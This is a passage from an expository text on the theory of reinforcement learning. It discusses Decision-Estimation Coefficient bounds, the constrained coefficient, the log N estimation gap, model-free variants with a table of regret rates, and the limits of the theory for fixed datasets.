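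With deterministic transitions and rewards, the lower bound of order d nearly matches the upper bound for Wen and Van Roy's algorithm, whose regret is at most of order dH. The two rows for linear Q* use the same features and the same kind of list, but their coefficients differ because, without noise, every action the learner tries gives an exact equation for the weights.

The third row is polynomial because the learner sees the states it passes through. Foster and colleagues note that the learner would need exponentially many episodes if it saw only its total reward. They also prove that discarding part of the observation never lowers the coefficient.

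The factored family of Sun and colleagues is an extreme case. With full states, any two models predict different final states under every policy, so their squared distance is always 2. If the reference is on the list, the coefficient is zero for any λ of at least 1/2. For a learner that sees only value profiles, the family behaves like a noiseless hidden leaf. When it is compared with an environment that never gives a reward, the coefficient is about 1 − 2λ/N, which is close to 1 until λ is comparable to N.

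Lists with low Bellman rank or witness rank also have small coefficients, with the rank in place of SK. Foster and colleagues point out that an algorithm can have low regret when these ranks are large, but not when the localised coefficient is large.

### A fixed budget of information

The localisation condition is awkward, and without it the lower bound can be false. The 2023 paper replaces the credit λ with a budget. In the *constrained* coefficient, the adversary may choose only models whose average squared distance from the reference under p is at most ρ²:

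constrained DEC(ρ) = min over p, max over these models M, of the average shortfall of p in M

After T episodes, a learner can't reliably distinguish models whose average squared distance is below about 1/T. Every learner must therefore lose roughly the constrained coefficient at ρ = 1/√T per episode. On the hidden path, the adversary again hides the secret where p is at most 1/N, and the budget allows a gap of Δ = ρ√N. At ρ = 1/√T this gap is √(N/T), so the learner loses about T × √(N/T) = √(NT) over T episodes. This derivation takes two lines and needs no separate localisation condition.

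The corresponding upper bound uses a larger budget, ρ² of order (log N)/T. Foster and Rakhlin give an example, adapted from the 2023 paper, where this bound is much better than the one with λ. There are N arms, one with reward 1 and the rest with reward 1/2, and an extra action that has reward 0 but reveals the best arm with probability β. Let T = 10,000, β = 0.01 and N = 10⁸. Repeating the extra action until it reveals the best arm takes 100 episodes on average, so the regret is about 100, or √T. The bound with the constrained coefficient matches this up to logarithmic factors, but E2D's guarantee with λ is at least of order T^(3/4), which is 1,000, because no single value of λ describes the trade-off. The two versions agree for most of the families Foster and Rakhlin study, and they prefer the one with λ for designing algorithms.

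### The factor log N in the upper bound

The general upper bound includes an estimation term, log N, that the general lower bound lacks. *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* calls this the only gap its results leave open.

The dependence on ln N is sometimes an artefact of the method. Suppose the screen on the hidden path also shows a background pattern unrelated to the rewards, and there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidate descriptions of how this pattern behaves. The list now has 2¹⁰²⁰ models and ln N rises from 13.9 to 707, which multiplies E2D's guarantee by about 7. But the learner could ignore the pattern, and the coefficient does not change. Foster and colleagues prove this for irrelevant observations in general.

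In other problems, estimation does make learning harder. Foster and colleagues consider a one-step problem where the learner picks a point in the d-dimensional unit ball and its average reward is a linear function of that point. The coefficient gives a lower bound of √(dT) and an upper bound of d√T up to logarithms, and the upper bound is correct. For N separate arms, however, the lower bound √(NT) is correct and the upper bound is too large by a factor of √(log N). A formula that gives the correct rate in both cases would need another quantity besides the coefficient and log N.

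In environments with S visible states, there are about HS²K transition probabilities to estimate, and E2D's regret is of order √(H⁴S³K²T). The best possible regret is √(HSKT), so the gap is a factor of H^(3/2) × S × √K. With 100 states, two actions and 20 steps, that factor is about 12,600.

One remedy is to estimate only which policy is best. Foster and colleagues prove a bound in which the number of policies that are optimal for some model replaces the number of models. They first proved only that a suitable algorithm exists, and later work constructed one. The bound depends on the natural log of these counts. In the 2021 family with a hidden subset of a million middle states, the log of the number of models is about 693,000, but two policies are enough, which reduces the term to ln 2, or about 0.69. This doesn't help on the hidden path, because every model there has its own best policy.

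This bound uses the coefficient of all mixtures of the models, as if the environment could switch to another model in every episode. A mixture of fully visible environments behaves like an environment with a hidden state, which brings back the difficulties of partial observation. Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2025), in *An Improved Model-Free Decision-Estimation Coefficient with Applications in Adversarial MDPs*, warn that for Markov decision processes the coefficient of the mixtures is often so large that the bound is useless.

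In the September 2026 version of their monograph, Foster and Rakhlin still describe the upper bounds as optimal only up to the estimation term. They consider the theory essentially complete for problems with one decision per round, but present reinforcement learning as the current frontier.

### Lists of value functions

We can apply the theory to a learner that has only candidate value functions by listing every model whose Q* is one of them. This works well for lower bounds and produces the table's rows for linear Q*. It often gives no useful upper bound, because the list of models can be enormous even when there are only two value functions, as in the hidden-subset family.

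Foster and colleagues replaced the number of models with the number of value functions in some problems with low Bellman rank, assuming Bellman completeness. The *optimistic* coefficient, a 2023 variant, extended this to more problems. Its algorithm explores partly by favouring functions that predict high values, as OLIVE does. Liu and colleagues removed the optimism, so their learner explores only to gain information. Their coefficient, Dig-DEC, is never larger than the optimistic one and can be much smaller in specially constructed cases. It also applies when transitions are fixed but an adversary changes the rewards between episodes, provided the rewards are linear in known features.

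They also improved how the regret grows with T. The last column converts their rates into the number of episodes needed for an average shortfall of ε, leaving out all other factors.

| How the learner tests its value functions | 2023 regret | 2025 regret | Episodes, 2023 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average errors, running the functions' own policies | T^(3/4) | T^(2/3) | 1/ε⁴ and 1/ε³ |
| Average errors, with separate exploratory actions | T^(5/6) | T^(7/9) | 1/ε⁶ and 1/ε^4.5 |
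| Squared errors, with Bellman completeness | T^(2/3) | √T | 1/ε³ and 1/ε² |

The last row matches the best optimistic algorithms for the first time. The second row is still worse than OLIVE, which also takes random actions to test its functions but needs only a number of episodes proportional to 1/ε². However, OLIVE is designed only to find a good policy, not to keep regret low during the search.

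Liu and colleagues call their method model-free because its regret bound does not depend on the number of models. Their learner may still use the models and states in any way, so their definition restricts it much less than the value profiles of Sun and colleagues do.

### Fixed datasets

In the game, the learner chooses the distribution p over policies. With a fixed dataset, somebody else has already made that choice, so the coefficient does not explain Chen and Jiang's bounds or the later ones for value functions. In the hidden-subset family, for example, a learner that plays episodes effectively chooses between two arms. The coefficient is therefore at most 2/λ, but this does not show how many records a learner with the dataset needs. Foster and Rakhlin's monograph does not cover learning from fixed datasets.
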